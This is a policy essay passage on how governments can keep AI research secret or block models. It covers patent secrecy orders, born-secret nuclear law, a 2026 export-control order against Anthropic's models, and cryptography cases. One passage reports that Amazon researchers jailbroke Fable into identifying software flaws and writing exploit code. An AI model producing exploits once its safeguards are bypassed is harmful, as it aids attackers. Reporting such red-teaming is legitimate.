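By February 2026 the total number of secrecy orders had reached 6,543, according to Hansen, who counted 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Secrecy orders are still rare. Squires (2026), the Patent Office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. The 356 orders in 2024 therefore amount to about one for every 1,300 applications.

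The share of new secrecy orders imposed on private inventors varies widely. It was 49 of 121 in fiscal 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), about half in 2018, and 76 of 674, or 11%, from 2020 to 2024. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the orders in 2024. The NSA requested two that year and none in the previous four, so it does not appear to use this power much, at least in its own name.

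No secrecy order on an AI training method is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because an order conceals the invention it covers. The public normally learns of the invention only if the government lifts the order and grants a patent. The government lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018, but when the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of those inventions had since been patented, the Patent Office had no record of one.

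### Two encryption devices in 1978

The best-known orders on private inventors concerned encryption. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong ciphers, a field the NSA had largely had to itself. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received one the same month for the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio that he had developed with three partners.

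Both inventors complained in public, which they could do without describing their devices. Davida's chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and the government withdrew the order in June. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later blamed the order on a bureaucratic mistake. Nicolai's order lasted until October, when the government lifted it after an appeal and more press coverage. The cases showed that publicity could force the government to back down, but no court ruled on either order, so the government's legal power remained intact.

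Davida could have avoided the secrecy order by publishing first. The NSA's director said in 1979 that if the inventor had chosen an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". An AI researcher today can likewise avoid one by posting a method online before applying for a patent, although other laws may still restrict publication.

Inventors in the United States can apply for a patent up to a year after disclosing an invention. Nestor argued that a reform that took effect in 2013 weakened the Secrecy Act by extending this grace period to more kinds of disclosure, including use and sale in foreign countries. Since then, inventors have also had a reason to publish early, because doing so stops a later publication by someone else from blocking their patent. The main deterrent to publishing early is that China and some European countries have much stricter rules on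 disclosure, so a company that wants patents there has to file first.

### Effects on later research

A secrecy order keeps an invention from foreign rivals, but also from everyone at home who might have built on it. Economists have tried to measure this harm in two studies.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies secrecy orders in the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued about 11,200 of them, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed. The orders covered inventions in many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Any one of four reviewing agencies could have an application made secret, but all four had to agree before the office lifted an order, so reviewers tended to leave orders in place. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Gross found 8,475 of the affected applications in archives, and left out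 the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret.

The mass release allowed Gross to study the effects of long and short periods of secrecy, since an application from 1940 could have been secret for about five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and filing year, and counted how often later patents cited them. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Wartime contractors showed no such effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

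Firms that had a large share of their applications ordered secret were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without a government customer. Gross was not certain whether these firms invented less or just applied for fewer patents, but thought they had probably invented less, since large firms would have found it easier to switch from patents to trade secrets.

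Products disappeared from the market as well. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About one in ten terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946.

The policy kept technology hidden. Gross tracked how often other patents and millions of scanned books used new words that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Until 1945, writers used these words no more often than new words from other patents. Their use then jumped and stayed higher, as one would expect if the orders had been holding the ideas back.

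De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied the peacetime act. They found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government had kept secret and later released. In the full American sample, the orders lasted about four years on average, and the longest lasted 23. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older patents on which the secret inventions had built and counted how many new inventions those older patents went on to inspire.

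They compared each older patent with others that matched it in technical class, filing year, type of owner (American or foreign) and exact number of citations up to the secrecy order. If the two groups diverged after that, the likely cause was that the order had hidden an invention in one line of research.

The main comparison used orders that had lasted more than three years, with 505 older patents in the affected group and 1,244 in the control group. During the secrecy period, the affected patents received 1.35 fewer citations each, against a sample average of 3.31, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues put the loss at about 41%. The loss grew to 45% when they counted five more years after publication, which suggests that lifting an order does not bring back the missing research. A statistical model designed for counts gave a loss of 29%.

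Several checks support the result. Orders of less than a year had no measurable effect, as expected, because the patent office then published nothing until it granted a patent. The decline also appeared among firms without defence contracts, which had less reason to stop patenting for fear of an order. However, the sample contains only inventions that the government eventually released, and these may differ from those it still keeps secret.

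The decline also depended on distance, appearing clearly only among inventors more than 500 kilometres from the owner of the older patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues concluded that nearby inventors pick up ideas without reading patents, while distant ones depend more on the published document. Much American AI research takes place around San Francisco Bay, so a secrecy order on an AI method would probably slow a nearby competitor less than one in another country.

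It is uncertain how well either result applies to AI, because most of the peacetime patents came from fields such as radar, explosives and materials. Of the 725 secret patents the economists could match, 18 were in the main class for computers and data processing. But if the effect is similar in AI, a state that issued many secrecy orders could improve its position relative to the public while the field as a whole advanced more slowly.

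### The constitutional objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. Nestor argued that secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional for this reason. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, the government's own secret history of the Vietnam War. It seems odd that officials can more easily silence an inventor whose information never came from the government.

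Nestor's second objection is that inventors can rarely bring the first one before a judge. The Damnjanovics sued, arguing that the order had violated their right to free speech. The Air Force replied that it had already lifted the order, so the injury was in the past, and the court agreed that it could no longer hear that claim. Had they sued while the order was in force, they would have faced strict limits on what they could disclose, even to make their case, and the government could have invoked state secrets. An inventor who expects an order cannot easily show that it is imminent. According to Nestor, this may deny inventors due process, meaning a fair chance to be heard.

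One argument for the act is that some inventions are dangerous. Courts have long accepted that a government may forbid certain disclosures, such as the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Nestor accepted this and thought the act as a whole may well be constitutional, even if particular orders are not. A government that could act only after a weapon design became public would be too late to keep it secret. Gross's evidence that wartime orders kept technology out of view also supports limited secrecy.

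The government does not grant every request for secrecy. The inventor Farag applied for a patent on a cheap way to enrich uranium and asked for a secrecy order. The Defense and Energy Departments refused, and Farag sued to force them. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2007, ruling that the danger of someone reading the application was "too remote and generalized" to give Farag a right to sue.

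Nestor's proposed reforms would keep the government's power to issue secrecy orders but make it easier to challenge. Congress could let judges review an order while it is in force, or preserve an inventor's right to bring a free-speech claim after the government lifts it. The Patent Office could also publish a version of its category list. Officials resist such disclosures, arguing that an adversary can combine harmless details to learn something sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, but a weak one for concealing whether a broad field such as AI training is on the list, since inventors need to know that to plan for an order.

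### British and Chinese rules

Britain has a similar system but has revealed more about it. Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the Intellectual Property Office can forbid publication of an application that might harm national security or public safety. In 2008 the office released its list of sensitive technologies with very few deletions, which makes the heavy redaction of the American list from the following year hard to justify. The two countries have an agreement on secret patents, so an American applicant under the mildest type of order can usually file in Britain, and a British one can usually file in the United States.

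The secrecy rules in Chinese patent law cover inventions that concern national security or other "vital interests" of the state, a broader test than the American one. Anyone who completes an invention in China must submit it to a secrecy review before applying abroad, or lose the right to a Chinese patent. China can also grant a patent and keep it secret, whereas the United States and Britain withhold the patent until secrecy ends. A separate Chinese office handles defence inventions.

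In 2012, at Congress's direction, the US Patent Office asked whether it should keep applications secret to protect "economic security" as well as national security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”*. Such a rule could have covered almost any valuable AI method. Business groups and patent lawyers objected that it would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the American patent system. The statute still refers only to national security.

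### Why secrecy orders miss most frontier AI

The act applies only to inventions that someone tries to patent, and the leading AI companies protect their training methods mainly as trade secrets. A trade secret needs no application and lasts as long as the company keeps it confidential. This suits training methods because the company runs them in its own data centre and customers see only the finished model. Applying for a patent would usually make the method public after 18 months, and the company would then struggle to prove that a competitor was using it privately.

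Patents on AI may also be worth less than others. James Edwards (2026) argues that American courts are more likely to strike down an AI patent than a comparable one in another field, and less likely to find that anyone has infringed it. His argument appears on the *Opinions and Editorials* page of Innovation Alliance, a group that lobbies for stronger patents.

AI companies patent some of their research, but they often publish it too. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in May 2017, and its researchers posted their paper on it the following month. To block the paper, the government would have had to recognise the design's importance within weeks, when few people in the field had.

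Applicants that need patents or take government money are the most exposed to secrecy orders. A start-up may need a patent to protect a method it has to describe to investors, and a university may need one to license a discovery. Chip designers have good reason to apply because a competitor can buy a chip and take it apart. An order on a new chip design could be important to a state that wanted to outbuild private companies, since every developer needs hardware.

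A company that keeps its methods to itself loses little under the act and may even gain if a competitor receives an order. Gross found that the wartime programme affected large firms less than small ones. If the government issued many orders on AI, more companies would presumably stop applying for patents, and its agencies would see fewer methods. Officials who discussed a peacetime programme in August 1945 already feared that it would lead inventors to hide their work.

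An order also does not stop other people from making the same discovery. If a second laboratory developed the start-up's training method independently, without knowing of the order, it could use the method, sell the resulting models and publish a full description. Researchers in other countries could do the same.

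## How private research and models can be classified or blocked

A company that never applies for a patent will not receive a secrecy order, so a government needs another power to restrict its work. In the United States, ordinary classification covers little of what private companies do. Nuclear research is an exception, because Congress made it secret no matter who does it. Congress has passed no such law for AI, and when officials decided in June 2026 to block two of Anthropic's models, they used export controls.

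### What officials can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for most classified information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. The information must also fall into one of several categories, such as scientific and technological matters related to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

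An official who learns that a private laboratory has discovered a dangerous training method can't simply classify it. The official can classify a government report about the method, which binds anyone with clearance who reads the report, but the laboratory can still publish. The Espionage Act, the main law against leaking defence secrets, doesn't prevent this either, because courts have generally read it as protecting information that the government itself holds closely.

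Companies can bring themselves under the rules by contract. A company that does classified work for the Pentagon has to protect the results, and one that accepts classified information has to protect anything it writes based on that information. For example, if the NSA told a developer how the agency's secret hacking benchmark worked, the developer could not publish the details. But a company that wants to publish freely can turn down the contract or the briefing.

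### Nuclear information is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category called Restricted Data. Since Congress revised the act in 1954, the category has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it.

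The definition does not depend on who produced the information. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that it applies even to academic research and takes effect without an official's decision. A physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would possess Restricted Data before anyone in the government had heard of it. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret". Nuclear weapons data stays secret until an official releases it, whereas ordinary information is restricted only if an official classifies it.

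The act punishes disclosure with up to life in prison if the person intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The penalty is lower if the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would do either. The act also lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS Industries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, thought that powerful lasers could squeeze tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fused and released energy. KMS wanted to build power stations and was spending its own money on the research. But the physics of squeezing a pellet overlaps with that of a hydrogen bomb, so the Atomic Energy Commission treated the work as Restricted Data. The commission also had a more ordinary claim over the work, because Brueckner had been one of its consultants and had seen its secrets.

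After long negotiations, the two sides signed an agreement in 1971 that let KMS continue at its own expense under the commission's security rules. In May 1974 the company reported the first fusion reactions produced by compressing a pellet with lasers, ahead of far better-funded government laboratories. It then ran short of funds and came to depend on government contracts.

An AI company under a similar law would lose the right to publish, and the government would decide whom it could tell about its work. Its researchers would need security clearances to work on their own ideas, which would exclude most of its foreign staff. A state seeking a monopoly could therefore control a private project without owning or funding it. KMS is an imperfect precedent, however, because Brueckner's earlier access to secrets makes it hard to tell how the commission would have treated an outsider.

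### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article, and the government asked a federal court to stop it. The government's lawyers argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if every source was public.

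They were asking for a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Lawyers usually take the test for national security cases from the 1971 Pentagon Papers decision. Under that test, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The wording has limited authority because it comes from an opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that only one other justice joined. The court's own short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of proof.

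Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted the government an injunction in March 1979. Warren accepted that the article was not a set of building instructions, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would lose the magazine time, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. He also pointed out that the Pentagon Papers were historical documents and that no statute had authorised an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one here.

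The injunction lasted about six months. In September the Madison newspaper *Press Connection* printed a letter by the amateur researcher Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled, so the decision binds no other court. Mark and Scher describe it as the only decision to directly address born secrets.

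Warren's ruling gives a government some encouragement, since it shows that a judge may suspend free speech when the feared harm is large enough. But the government in that case failed to keep the secret because other people could work it out. Far more people do AI research than study bomb designs, so AI secrets would probably be harder to keep.

### Encryption code as speech

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper describing it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition, which meant that posting it online would count as exporting arms. Bernstein sued in 1995.

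Bernstein argued that cryptographers explain ideas to each other in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, so requiring a licence to publish it meant requiring a licence to speak. The trial court agreed, and in 1999 so did a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states, by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials could refuse a licence more or less as they wished, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge.

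The appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, and that decision cancelled the 1999 ruling. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Later courts have accepted that source code can be speech, but they have upheld several restrictions because they gave more weight to what a program does when a computer runs it.

This distinction matters for AI because a developer can publish a training method, the code that implements it, or the finished weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the method and the code, since engineers write, read and discuss them much as students do in a graduate course. They think it probably does not protect weights, which are machine instructions that no one can read. If they are right, a government could more easily block the release of a finished model than of a paper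 explaining how to build one.

Their main authority for the point about weights, the appeals court's decision in Bernstein's case, is weak. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, and write that the court declined to protect it. The panel expressly left open whether object code is protected, because Snuffle had not been published as object code. They also describe Snuffle at one point as a tool for finding security flaws, although it was an encryption program.

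### A proposal to classify AI research

Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They examined two policies that Congress might adopt. Under the first, developers would need government approval to train or release powerful models. Under the second, which they based on the Atomic Energy Act, chosen agencies could classify AI research done outside the government. Publishing the classified research would carry the same consequences as leaking other secrets.

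They consider both policies sound, but do not insist that Congress give them priority. They want to keep dangerous methods from criminals and terrorists, prevent the development of AI that humans cannot control, and deny valuable ideas to rival countries. The last aim makes the proposal relevant to a monopoly, because a law passed for safety would also let the government hide any AI advance it wanted to keep for itself.

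Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can classify private AI research under existing law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance, and AI is plainly such a question. Mark and Scher also reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute, because they think it exists to secure supplies for national defence and a president who used it to restrict models or research would risk a lawsuit.

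Even with a new law, an agency might be too slow. A White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and the review of the final rule 90 more. Approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take a further 208 days. By then the rule might describe a generation of models no longer in use, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure.

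The constitutional obstacle is harder to remove. According to a 2025 paper, courts would probably treat an order against publishing AI research as a prior restraint, so the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The paper conceded that AI had not yet shown destructive power like the atomic bomb's. The government has better evidence now, since models have found serious flaws in sensitive computer systems, but a judge would have to consider the particular research it wanted to block. Publishing a better training method would harm nobody until someone spent a great deal of money training a model with it and someone else misused the model, so the damage would be hard to call immediate. The government would have a much stronger case against publishing working code that broke a widely used form of encryption.

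The comparison with nuclear weapons also has problems. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy helped limit the number of countries with the bomb to nine, but the difficulty of obtaining plutonium and enriched uranium may explain this just as well. They acknowledge that AI developers face lower physical barriers. Congress could define atomic weapons data fairly narrowly because few people need it for anything else, but the same AI methods improve weapons, medical research and customer service. A definition broad enough to cover the dangerous methods would probably make much of computer science secret.

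An approval system for models would have a better chance in court. Courts allow licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judges can review them, and the government has to justify a refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher reason that courts might accept a similar argument about a model that could help terrorists build biological weapons.

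Instead of seeking an injunction, a government might threaten researchers with prosecution if they publish. The threat alone could silence most of them. At trial, though, prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets to prove that the first disclosure did harm.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive computer security work. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

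Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

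At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that a customer who later sued claimed the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

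Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not explain how or say what evidence he had. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set by law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

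On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

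By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made several commitments to the government:

- It would give agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, with its own staff to help test both.
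- It would tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Lutnick's final letter also made Anthropic responsible for finding and dealing with security risks, and for reporting malicious activity to the government. He warned that the department could reimpose the controls, DW reported. The government thus ended the dispute with better access to Anthropic's future models than it had before, even though the 2 June executive order had made such access voluntary.

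### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something that previously needed none. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

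Lutnick cited two legal powers. One is a regulation on exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. Neither power fits the order well. The regulation covers specific countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a user in London or Tokyo.

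A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a release of the technology. A person who types a question into Fable sees the answer but never the weights, design or source code. Commerce stated in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release.

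The government could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from a program's object code to something like its source code.

Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, at least in part. The weights are clearly technology, so the department could probably restrict foreign employees who handle them, although this might remove the researchers best able to repair the safeguards. Some of a model's answers might also count as technology if they helped someone build controlled hacking tools. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend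 export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure, asking whether the department had skipped steps that the 2018 act requires before officials control an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

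### The dispute over motive

Sacks presented the controls as a last resort against a company that had put sales before safety. He said the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyber weapon. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness".

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

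A third explanation is that officials were worried about safety and used the only legal power they had ready. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* favours this reading and treats the ban on foreigners as a side effect of using export law. This explanation fits how quickly the government restored access once Anthropic had changed its filter, and it fits the treatment of OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to government-approved partners. The evidence does not rule out hostility as well, since officials who distrusted Anthropic would have been quicker to coerce it.

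Whatever the original motive, some officials now regard export controls as a general way to put pressure on AI companies. Kessler told the House committee that companies knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in October when he was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were, and recalled that Anthropic had come under them within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

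### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Speed | Reach | Exposure to courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Immediate | Information the government owns or controls | Low |
| Born-secret rule | Automatic | Nuclear data from any source; AI would need a new law | High if the government tries to stop publication |
| Secrecy order | Months after an application | Inventions that someone tries to patent | Low |
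| Approval system for models | Slow to set up | Every developer the law covers | Moderate, with review built in |
| Export-control letter | Hours | Foreign access, and in practice all access to a public model | Low at first, and largely untested for AI |

Export controls are by far the fastest way to block a private model under existing law, and they are difficult to challenge. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the usual form of court review, so a company has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The company also needs those same officials to lift the block on its product. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, negotiated instead of suing.

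One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which gave the government grounds to argue that there was nothing left for a judge to decide. The hydrogen bomb and encryption cases had also ended without a final ruling after the government gave way. A government that drops a restriction when it causes too many problems can avoid a precedent that would stop it from trying again.

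The public learned of the June order because it switched off a product people were using. If Commerce sent a similar letter before a launch, the company could delay the model and give another reason, and outsiders might never learn of the letter.

Other countries have comparable powers. In 2020 China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. Britain can also restrict software exports, but its Export Control Act of 2002 protects scientific communication and publication from unnecessary interference.

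An export-control letter can cut off a model's users, but it does not give the government the model. Anthropic still had the weights in June, and its American staff could presumably keep working on them. Some government users lost access along with everyone else. The controls also do little to restrict open research, because American export rules generally exempt technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. The government could block much less if a developer published its methods or released its weights for anyone to download.

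## How an agency gains a lead from public research while hiding its own

A government can easily use published research, even though it would struggle to block its publication. Turchin expected a secret agency to stay ahead of public knowledge by reading all published research without publishing its own. This only works if the agency discovers something worth hiding and outsiders keep publishing.

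Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, is the best-documented precedent. Governments and former insiders have disclosed enough to show what agencies discovered before university researchers did.

### Public-key encryption

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to share a secret key beforehand. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wondered whether the receiver alone could secure the message, without a shared key. He drew on an American idea from the Second World War for protecting telephone calls. The receiver adds noise to the line to hide the caller's voice from eavesdroppers, then subtracts the noise, which only the receiver can do. The US government had promptly classified this idea, according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, so Ellis had a clue that university researchers lacked.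 In January 1970 he showed in a classified paper that encryption without a shared key was possible in principle, but his scheme needed impractically large tables.

Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which would have taken far too long to work out from the product with the methods known at the time. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

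Outsiders soon caught up. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a key exchange much like Williamson's. The following year three researchers at MIT published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists* attributes the silence to GCHQ's wish to hide how closely it worked with the NSA.

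GCHQ seems to have gained little from inventing public-key cryptography first. The computers of the early 1970s were too slow to run the method at a useful speed (Singh, 1999, *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*), and the agency was reportedly unsure that it was safe (Pessimists Archive, *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*). The open version started a new field of research and became the basis of most internet security. The GCHQ researchers also apparently never thought of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. Diffie and Hellman introduced them (U.S. Department of Defense, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*).

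The evidence that GCHQ was first comes from its own files, and the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned it. Schneier on Security reported that experts accept the claim.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. IBM developed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and it became a US national standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design. One of the designers gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), which revealed that the IBM team had known since at least 1974 about a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

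DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the secret key and then replaces small groups of bits using lookup tables called S-boxes. An attacker without the key cannot trace a single message through the rounds, because the input to every S-box depends on key bits. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker instead tracks the difference between two messages. DES mixes the same key bits into both, so the key cancels out of the difference.

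The attacker exploits a bias in the S-boxes, which turn some input differences into a particular output difference more often than chance would. For one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2. By having a great many pairs of messages encrypted and looking for the most probable pattern, the attacker can work out bits of the key.

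IBM chose its S-boxes so that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, at most 8 could produce the same output difference. It also arranged them so that a difference had to pass through many S-boxes, each of which cut the attacker's odds to a quarter or less of what they had been. The best attack that outsiders later found needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by a machine that held the key, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

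After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret because revealing it would have reduced the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. Outsiders found it piece by piece. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir still described it as "a new type of cryptanalytic attack" in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

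Keeping the attack secret protected users of DES but left others exposed. NTT's designers did not know about the attack and built a cipher that was vulnerable to it. It is not publicly known whether the NSA used the technique to read foreign messages, but the agency had well over a decade to do so.

The NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the secret key of DES from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56, according to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL. A shorter key leaves fewer possible keys to try, and trying them all takes a lot of computing power but little ingenuity. So the agency helped fix a weakness that any clever mathematician might have found, while trying to worsen one that mainly benefited the organisations with the most computers.

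### How long the leads lasted

| Result | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead | Known use while secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years | Little or none |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years | Little or none |
| Key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years | Little or none |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990, some ideas in 1988 | 14 to 16 years | Strengthening DES |

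GCHQ's lead shrank as the work moved from an idea to a practical method. The agency took nearly four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while the Americans took about one year to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA. Publishing the problem put it in front of many more mathematicians. The lead in differential cryptanalysis probably lasted longer largely because few people outside government and IBM were trying to break ciphers in the 1970s.

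Secret leads may last longer than these cases suggest. An agency has little reason to disclose a discovery that outsiders have not yet made, so the public record mostly contains leads that have ended. But far more people work on AI today than studied ciphers in 1974, which should make rediscovery faster.

### A simple model of the lead

The following model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions. Suppose everyone outside the agency together makes one unit of progress a month.

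- Outsiders publish a share *p* of their results, and the agency needs *d* months to absorb them.
- The agency makes *a* units of progress a month and publishes nothing.
- Hidden results reach the other side through leaks, theft or rediscovery. Half of any batch gets across in *h* months, so *h* is the half-life of a secret.

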